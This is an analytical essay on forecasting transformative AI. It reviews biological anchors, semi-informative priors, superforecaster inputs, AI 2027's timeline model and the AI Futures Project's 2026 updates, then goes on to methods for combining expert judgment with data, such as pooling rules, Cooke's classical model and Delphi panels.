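The simplest anchor is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) come to 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest anchor is all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another uses the amount of information in the human genome. The other three assume an AI model roughly as large as the brain. They differ in how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well, which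 ranges from seconds to years.

Cotra then gave 65% of the weight to the three brain-sized models together, 10% each to the evolution and genome anchors, and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

The remaining steps estimate when a company could afford that much computation:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

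Algorithmic efficiency is how much a model can achieve per FLOP of training, which rises as training methods improve. Cotra's best guess was about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, and her overall median for transformative AI was also 2050. Two years later, she moved the median to 2040.

| Input | Measured or judged | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | Judged, from rough figures in biology | Unknown, though AI has passed the lowest figure |
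| Weights on the anchors | Judged | Unknown |
| Price of compute | Past prices measured, future halving time judged | Growth close to forecast |
| Spending on the largest training run | Judged, up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP | Growth close, but the forecast of $1 billion by 2025 looked high in 2023 |
| Algorithmic progress | One measured study, adjusted by judgment | About 3× a year, against a forecast of 1.3× |

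### One bad input

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a study of image classifiers. The best 2019 model matched the accuracy of a 2012 model with 44 times less compute, which meant the compute required had halved about every 16 months. She thought progress toward transformative AI would be slower because researchers couldn't optimize for it directly, so she assumed a halving every two to three and a half years. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input and that many readers would want to change it.

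Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 review by John Crox to compare Cotra's inputs with what happened. Her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because each year compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

A simplified version of the model assumes that transformative AI needs 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times what GPT-3 used, and that effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020.

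| Growth rates used | Yearly growth | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's for both inputs | 3.6× | 2041 |
| Actual compute, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7× | 2037 |
| Cotra's compute, actual algorithms | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Actual for both | 10.7× | 2031 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes eight of the ten years. Even the unadjusted 16-month halving time would have been too slow, because it implies progress of only 1.7× a year.

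Crox put the newer numbers into a descendant of Cotra's model and got an estimated AGI date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten considers this a success for the method, since one or two corrections would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. But 2030 only matches what many people now expect. Nobody has observed how much compute transformative AI requires, and the rerun still uses an estimate based on judgment.

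Astral Codex Ten also argues that the anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging the anchors hides errors instead of removing them. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in nematodes, tiny worms whose nerve cells had no obvious part in making humans intelligent. If a procedure produces an estimate like that, its other estimates are suspect too.

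The second argument is stronger, because averaging helps when several noisy methods measure the same quantity, and Cotra's anchors are rival guesses about what the quantity is. The choice among them also makes a large difference. In her model, the compute needed rises in proportion to how long the AI has to work before anyone can judge the result. Going from one second to one year multiplies it by about 30 million, which delays arrival by over 13 years at the growth rate she assumed and by 7 at the actual rate. Some disputes about the anchors are minor. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* recalculates the evolution figure from the energy that animals use and gets upper bounds two to five times lower than Cotra's estimate, which changes the arrival date by about a year at most.

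Several people noticed problems early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent the least time on one of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic progress and the price of compute, which made the final forecast too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as forecasters now typically expect.

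A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed what counted as a respectable date, and that if one input had pointed to 2030, Cotra might have adjusted another without noticing. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, answered that only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed, so she had little freedom to choose. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress. So she had some freedom, though nobody has shown that social pressure influenced how she used it.

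### Seventy years of failure

In 2021, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used "semi-informative priors" to forecast transformative AI without estimating what it would require. He treated AI research as a series of trials, all of which had failed so far, and estimated the probability that the next one would succeed.

The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Before any trials, this gives 50%, which is far too high for AI in its first year. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance *p* of success on the first trial. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next one is:

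1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

If *p* is one half, this is Laplace's rule. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next *m* trials, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the chance of at least one success:

*m* / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1)

If each year is one trial and the first began with the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, that makes 70 failures by the summer of 2026. If *p* is 1/300, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, or 0.27%, and the chance within 25 years is 25/394, or about 6%.

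| First-trial chance *p* | Next year | Within 25 years | Within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 26% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 13% | 31% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 7% |

All four rows use the same historical data. In the formula, 1/*p* acts as a number of earlier failures, so a forecaster who starts at 1/1,000 is in effect assuming that AI had already failed about a thousand times before 1956. Seventy real failures then hardly change the estimate. With *p* at 1/300, they lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the first guess.

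The chance of success also depends on how a trial is defined. If AI researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the past seventy, and *p* is still 1/300, the chance of success in those ten years is 16% when a trial is a fixed amount of work (70 trials) but under 3% when a trial is a calendar year. Davidson combined several definitions and starting dates, and Epoch AI summarizes his result as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

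The method is designed to ignore what AI can already do, so it counts a year in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis as one more failure, the same as a year in which nothing happens. It is therefore a useful starting point for someone who has no other evidence, but it makes a poor final forecast for anyone who has other evidence to use.

### When the same people gave two different answers

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their forecasts with Cotra's.

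| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs and Cotra's estimate of the compute needed, the model's median moved to about 2090. The slower spending growth they expected accounted for more of the delay than any other input.

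Hadshar did the same with Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a May 2023 model that uses no biology. It uses scaling laws, which relate a language model's training compute to how well it predicts text, to estimate how much compute would make a language model's long pieces of writing indistinguishable from a human expert's. Epoch's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, gave a median of 2036. The superforecasters' inputs gave 2065 and the experts' gave 2052.

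Those dates are late, but the participants were far more skeptical when asked directly. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

| Chance by 2070 | Biological anchors | Direct Approach | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 35% | 53% | 3.75% |
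| Experts | Similar to the above | 65% | 16% |

There is no strict contradiction here. The superforecasters never endorsed Cotra's estimate of the compute needed, and her model stops when that compute becomes affordable. They may have thought that AI would need much more compute, or that powerful AI wouldn't make the economy grow so fast.

Another answer from the same survey helps to separate these possibilities. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor. Dividing this by the 35% chance of enough affordable compute gives about a 37% chance that such compute would lead to AGI by 2070. Dividing the 3.75% chance of 15% growth by the 13% chance of AGI gives about a 29% chance that AGI would produce that growth. Ratios of medians are rough, but these indicate that the superforecasters doubted both steps.

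Doubt about the second step is a serious position, and economists surveyed in 2026 largely shared it. But the direct answers are inconsistent. The median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070 and only 3% by 2100, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count toward the 2100 forecast. The experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Hadshar reports that the same experts had given a median of 16.9% for 2100 during the tournament itself. The respondents probably didn't work out their answers carefully, given how much they vary.

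The inputs were also inaccurate. Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at about $60 million, already well above the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024. The superforecasters' growth rate implies that the largest run in 2050 will cost only about $300 million. Algorithmic progress was also more than twice as fast as they expected. More accurate inputs would have given earlier dates from both models and widened the gap, so inaccurate inputs can't explain it.

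The models deserve more trust than the direct answers on when AGI will arrive. Their inputs concern prices and spending, which forecasters can check within a year or two, and critics can replace any that prove wrong. A direct answer of 13% comes with no inputs to check or replace. For explosive growth, neither model has a step that represents factories, regulation or consumer demand, so the superforecasters were right to lower the probability to account for them. However, their answers are inconsistent and therefore a poor guide to how far to lower it.

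### AI 2027 and its growth curve

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says later read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the period. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date for superintelligence, but they supported the scenario with several technical appendices, including a timelines model.

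The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a person. One version extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. Finally, the model moves the forecast earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

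The forecasters gave about 40% to an ordinary exponential and 40% to a "superexponential", in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, concentrates on this second curve. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the first *n* doublings take:

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = *T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

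As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10*T*. If *T* is 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The next table shows the effect without any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Start and target | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to one month of work | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes to ten years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
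| 15 nanoseconds to ten years of work | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that can only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds becomes a superhuman coder eight months after one that starts at 15 minutes. The measured starting point therefore hardly affects the forecast, which depends mainly on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters chose the 10% by judgment and at first entered it without any uncertainty.

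They did give reasons for expecting acceleration. Someone who can finish a one-month project may need few extra skills for a two-month one, so later doublings could be easier. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would also have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. Titotal objects that long projects require experience and that AI has far fewer examples of them to learn from. Another argument, about companies releasing their models sooner after training, actually supported slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

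Lifland accepted some of the other criticisms and added uncertainty to the 10%. He defended the overall model as the "least bad" available, and argued that publishing it showed readers where the forecast came from and let people like titotal find its faults. Titotal thinks a model needs strong theoretical reasons or a good fit to past data before anyone bases decisions on it. Lifland asked which timeline model meets that standard.

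Probably none does, but that is a better reason to publish the model than to believe its dates. The arguments for acceleration justify a curve that bends upward, but not the specific assumption that each doubling is 10% faster, rather than 3% or 20%. At 3%, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 59 months, compared with 37 at 10%.

### Grading the first year

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* included many numbers that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared progress on each measure with the predicted pace. They found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, newer data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

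OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but they rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.

The overall figure depends on how the grades are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The newsletter Second Thoughts raised the more serious objection that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's contribution to the speed of software research was, by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the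 prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which customers don't pay for.

Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph that accompanied the scenario, because the authors had drawn the graph incorrectly. We can't tell from either figure whether titotal was right about the curve, because after one year a 15-minute horizon would reach 95 minutes with steady doubling and 115 minutes with the superexponential, and METR's error bars are much wider than that difference.

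### One model, three forecasters

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model with the AI Futures Model. The new model simulates how compute, human researchers and AI's research contributions drive progress, in thousands of runs with different values for the uncertain inputs. Forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute it will take to reach the first major milestone, the Automated Coder.

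At first, the forecasters based this decision on time horizons. By August 2026 they had added coding uplift and company revenue. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* attributes the change to uncertainty about what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and to strong disagreement about the shape of the time-horizon curve. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if three separate teams had chosen the inputs.

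Each forecaster entered his own estimates and his own weights for the three methods.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together, share their data and use the same code, but their medians are up to 26 months apart and their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. All of that difference comes from their judgment. Their estimates had also been changing quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before April.

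### The update of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, changed the forecasts again. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would then rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

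The most important new input was an estimate that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which METR based partly on measurement and partly on a guess. METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration in the rise in scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It then guessed, by its own description, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives a factor of about 1.7. If the true acceleration were 1.5 and AI accounted for half of it, the factor would be 1.25.

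Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by filtering the model, keeping only the runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the median became later, because growth between the two months was then slower than in most of the remaining runs. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

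Filtering is a standard technique, but here it relies on a small, extreme part of the model's original range, where the forecasters had the least reason to choose their inputs carefully. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Someone who fully trusted the August model should have doubted METR's estimate instead. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a factor this high if it was real and a 10% chance if it was not. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real rises only to 25% (0.032 out of 0.128). The forecasters moved much further than that, so they evidently trusted METR more than their own model. This was defensible, since METR had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and staff. But the forecast moved to 2027 because of the forecasters' judgment about which source to believe, which came from outside the model.

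The people who built the earlier models have also revised their views. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a "strong update" toward shorter timelines and a more moderate one toward AI progress continuing to accelerate after AI takes over AI research. All of them were reacting to the same METR report about one company, so their agreement adds little to its evidence.

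In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) reconsiders METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed. He now thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, which would mean AI contributed less to it. He also argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually think AI will need data from other fields, which are slow to provide it, and METR's report contains no evidence about this.

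His second objection applies more to the 35–65% forecast than to the one about AI researchers. An AI that designs excellent training runs could still lack the data to become an excellent surgeon or diplomat, but the model treats acquiring those skills as more of the same research. The forecast for AI researchers can at least be tested by the end of 2027, but only if AI companies don't slow down, because the forecast is conditional on that.

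## Methods for combining expert judgment with data

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had to choose between their own model and METR's estimate, and they mostly sided with METR. Forecasters with two conflicting estimates can also combine them. The arithmetic is simple if they know how wrong each source has been. Otherwise, they have to use procedures that depend more on judgment.

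### Two ways to average probabilities

The simplest rule is the linear average. If forecaster *i* gives an event the probability pᵢ and has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the combined probability is:

p = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

The other common rule is the geometric mean of odds. Each forecaster's odds are oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). The rule raises each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight, multiplies the results together and converts the product back into a probability:

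o = Π oᵢ^wᵢ, and p = o / (1 + o)

Suppose an economist gives transformative AI a 1% chance by 2035, an engineer gives it 50%, and both have equal weight. The linear average is 25.5%. The geometric mean of their odds (1/99 and 1) is about 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. If they had given 40% and 50%, both methods would give about 45%.

The geometric mean gives much more weight to extreme answers than the linear average does. If the economist lowers her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the linear average falls by half a percentage point, but the geometric mean falls from 9% to 1%. That is appropriate if she has strong evidence, but gives her far too much influence if she typed a tiny number to express a vague doubt, as some survey respondents may do.

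Averaging people's dates or ranges is usually a mistake. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another who is 90% sure it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Similarly, averaging "2030" and "2080" gives 2055, a date that both forecasters may consider unlikely. Averaging the two experts' probabilities instead gives a forecast spread between 0 and 11.

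Sometimes the combined probability should be more extreme than any of the individual ones. As *Better forecasting* explains, the team that won the US intelligence community's tournament gave extra weight to its top forecasters and then "extremized" the average, moving it away from 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that raises their probability to 70%. Together, the three clues justify odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three people found the *same* clue, the combined probability should still be 70%. An analyst who sees only three forecasts of 70% can't tell which case applies.

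### What an expert adds to a trend

The same problem arises when a forecaster combines an expert with a trend extrapolation. Suppose neither is systematically too early or too late. Let T be the typical size of the trend's error, E the typical size of the expert's, and ρ the correlation between them. The weight on the expert that minimizes the expected squared error is:

w = (T² − ρTE) / (T² + E² − 2ρTE)

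The table sets the trend's error at 1 and the expert's at 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the expert | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 0.98 | 1.19 |

If the expert's errors are independent of the trend's, including the expert improves the forecast considerably, even if she is much less accurate than the trend. At a correlation of 0.6, she adds almost nothing, and weighting the two forecasts equally is worse than using the trend alone. Above 0.67, the best weight on the expert is negative, so if she expects a later date than the trend does, the best combined forecast is slightly earlier than the trend's.

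If an expert looked at the trend and then adjusted it at random, her errors would have a correlation of 0.67 with the trend's errors. She would add only noise to the forecast. She deserves weight only if her adjustments tend to correct the trend's errors. An AI researcher who has seen the same METR chart as everyone else is therefore worth consulting only for what she knows beyond it. This quantifies the earlier concern about counting the same evidence twice.

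Asking more experts doesn't help much if they tend to make the same errors. If a hundred experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their average has a tenth of one expert's typical error. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the average has 78% of one expert's typical error, which makes it less accurate than the average of two such experts with independent errors.

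To estimate the weights, a forecaster needs past cases with an expert forecast, a trend forecast and a known outcome. No such cases exist for transformative AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same difficulty in their field, where feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Questions about next year's benchmarks provide some pairs of expert and trend errors, but an expert who makes the same mistakes as the trend over six months may make different ones over twenty years.

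Even ten fully relevant cases would leave the weight very uncertain. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9, and the best weight on the expert anywhere from 30% to −60%. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* (Huang, Broomell and Golman) notes that small samples often produce unstable weights, and that a simple average can then do better than the supposedly optimal one.

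The formula also assumes that errors have a typical size. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that the errors in a large set of expert forecasts had very fat tails, meaning that very large errors were common. Its simulations show that averages of such numbers may never converge, however many people contribute. This is one reason to prefer medians, which also improved accuracy in the 2022 tournament.

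### Weighting experts by test questions

In 1988, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to measure experts' errors, and analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the method in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts answer the questions of interest as well as calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

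The analysts then score each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the true answer about once in ten questions. The chance of missing three or more out of ten is 7%, and the chance of missing five or more is 0.2%. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because "between 5% and 10%" is more useful than "between 3% and 90%". Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

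Here is a simplified example with three experts. (The full accuracy score also counts how many answers fall above and below the expert's medians.)

| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.65 | 82% |
| Greta | 3 | 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 18% |
| Hugo | 5 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.006 | Under 1% |

Hugo gave the narrowest ranges, but that can't make up for missing half the questions. In real panels, information scores differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude, so accuracy largely determines the weights. The method also gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a set minimum.

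Early tests of this method had mixed results. The best recent evidence comes from Cooke and colleagues, who examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Shuffling answers among the members of each panel almost never produced differences between experts as large as the real ones, so some experts seem to be reliably better than others.

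However, the improvement came from narrower ranges. Statistical accuracy was slightly worse with performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. That is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable number, but it is less attractive for forecasting transformative AI, where overconfidence is probably the bigger danger.

Much of the benefit also comes from asking experts for ranges. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but combining their full distributions, with or without performance weights, gave a median close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. The paper calls the second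 figure a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a reduction of 39%. The comparison also favors performance weighting because it uses the same questions that set the weights.

Relying only on the top scorer is also risky. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) left out one question at a time and found that both weighting schemes did significantly better than the best expert.

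At least one AI survey has borrowed the idea of calibration questions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports on a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, who gave dates for five levels of transformative AI. Their forecasts for the lowest levels were the earliest and the least uncertain. According to Gruetzemacher, the calibration answers helped explain why respondents disagreed about the most extreme levels. This suggests that better-calibrated respondents had different opinions from the others, but not that their opinions were more accurate.

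Colson and Cooke think the ideal subject for expert judgment is a question like the toxicity of a new chemical in humans, which scientists cannot ethically measure but can compare with results in animals. At the other extreme they put the behavior of a god, for which there are no related measurements. They add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behavior. Transformative AI falls between these extremes. Benchmark scores could serve as the related measurements, but nobody has shown that people who predict benchmarks well also predict changes in society well.

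### Delphi panels

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to improve experts' answers before averaging them. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list its four features. Panelists stay anonymous, they answer the same questions over several rounds, a facilitator tells them between rounds what the others answered, and the final forecast is the mean or median of the last round.

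Suppose twelve AI researchers each give a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The facilitator sends everyone the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers. Researchers outside that range explain their dates, the facilitator shares the explanations without names, and everyone answers again. Because of this anonymity, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, who can then change her mind without embarrassment. Rowe and Wright recommend panels of 5 to 20 people and about three rounds.

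In the reviewed studies, Delphi was more accurate in 12 comparisons with a simple average of forecasts from people who never interacted, less accurate in 2 and equally accurate in 2. Compared with ordinary group meetings, it was more accurate in 5 cases, less accurate in 1 and equally accurate in 1. If Delphi made no difference, the chance of it doing better in at least 12 of the 14 untied comparisons with averages would be below 1%. The chance of it doing better in at least 5 of the 6 untied comparisons with meetings would be about 11%, so the evidence that Delphi is more accurate than group meetings is rather weak.

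Many of these studies also used students, and some asked for facts from an almanac, such as the diameter of Jupiter, so they may well understate what Delphi can do with real experts. In a 1971 experiment, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. But according to Gruetzemacher's 2019 review, nobody had yet tested how accurately Delphi forecasts technology.

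The feedback panelists get between rounds seems to matter a good deal. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw only the group's average changed their answers more than people who saw other panelists' reasons, but their changes didn't tend to make them more accurate. When people who saw reasons changed their answers, the new answers were usually more accurate.

Delphi is risky for AI timelines if panelists share only numbers. Their answers generally converge over the rounds, which is easy to mistake for evidence. If twelve researchers move toward 2040 because it is the median, their errors become more correlated and the panel looks more certain, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

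The choice of panelists also affects the forecast date. *Past speculations of the future* cites an analysis of large technology Delphi surveys in Germany and Austria in the 1990s, in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable were more optimistic than those who rated themselves a little lower. A panel of only leading specialists may therefore give earlier dates than a broader panel.

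*Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda with the same title as the report on the 2019 survey, used the Delphi technique to ask experts which forecasting methods deserve more work. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 finished. They considered statistical methods more promising overall, but thought adding judgment to them could be quite beneficial.

### Adjusting a statistical forecast

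One way to combine expert judgment with data is to extrapolate a trend and then have experts adjust the result. Gruetzemacher recommends this for uncertain subjects where specialist knowledge is critical, as long as the procedure is structured and includes steps to counter experts' biases. In trend-impact analysis, a structured version that RAND developed in the 1960s, experts name events that could change the trend, and an analyst adjusts the extrapolation to account for them.

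At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, METR's longest time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a month of work in about 18 months. Suppose experts see a 25% chance of a chip shortage that would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. The adjusted forecast is then a 75% chance of 18 months and a 25% chance of 37 months. It's better to report both than their average of 23 months, which matches neither scenario. Critics can also dispute the 25% and the effect of the shortage separately, which they can't do when an expert says "a bit later than the trend".

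Experts may be more useful for correcting a forecast's starting point than its growth rate. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are better at judging the current situation than at predicting change. If an AI company's staff know that an unreleased model already has a 54-hour horizon, the forecast should move one doubling, or seven months, earlier.

Too few adjustments to AI trends have been scored to tell whether they help. In 2026, Cotra adjusted the trend in time horizons upward, which seems to have helped, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower growth than the recent trend, and its forecast was probably too low.

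Technical experts may also know little about whether people will adopt a technology. Hybrid elicitation tries to fix this by alternating between experts on the technology and experts on adoption and public policy. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Wider ranges are probably an improvement, since experts' ranges for energy costs were too narrow, but a wide range can still miss the actual value.

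This approach suits transformative AI better than most of the others, because the largest disagreement among forecasters is about how the economy would respond to very capable AI. An AI researcher could forecast what the systems will be able to do, and an economist could use that forecast to estimate how quickly firms would adopt them. The researcher could then revise her forecast, since slow adoption would mean less revenue for the next round of training.

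### A map of technologies

Gruetzemacher's holistic framework, proposed in 2019, is the most ambitious attempt to combine expert judgment with data. He thought a date alone was not a very useful forecast. His framework combines statistical trends, mined data, expert surveys and interviews, and written scenarios into a map of the technologies that could lead to transformative AI. He called the central step judgmental distillation mapping.

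The map is a network of perhaps six to twenty technologies, with arrows showing which ones lead to others. The technologies at the edge are close enough to forecast with ordinary methods, such as a Delphi panel or a group of superforecasters. Nobody can forecast the later ones directly, so experts judge which earlier technologies they depend on, and a computer simulates the map many times to estimate when they might arrive.

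Suppose a robot that can do any household job needs both a better hand and a better memory, and takes two years to build once both exist. The hand is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2032, and the memory in 2029 or 2035. Building starts when the later part arrives, so the four equally likely combinations give completion dates of 2031, 2034, 2037 and 2037. Someone who used only the average date for each part, 2030 and 2032, would predict 2034 and miss the 50% chance of 2037.

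The simulation's accuracy depends on the arrows, which come from expert judgment, as do the inputs to the timeline models. If AI can build the robot without a better hand, the map's structure is wrong, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. The timing of the parts may also be linked. If the same research speeds up both the hand and the memory, the robot arrives in either 2031 or 2037, not in the years between.

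Gruetzemacher admits that the method is expensive. It needs many experts, and a team of forecasters to write individual questions for them and combine their answers, which gives the team many chances to insert its own opinions. The results of each round help to choose the questions for the next, and rounds might take place once a year. A separate planning stage then adds politics and economics, which the map leaves out.

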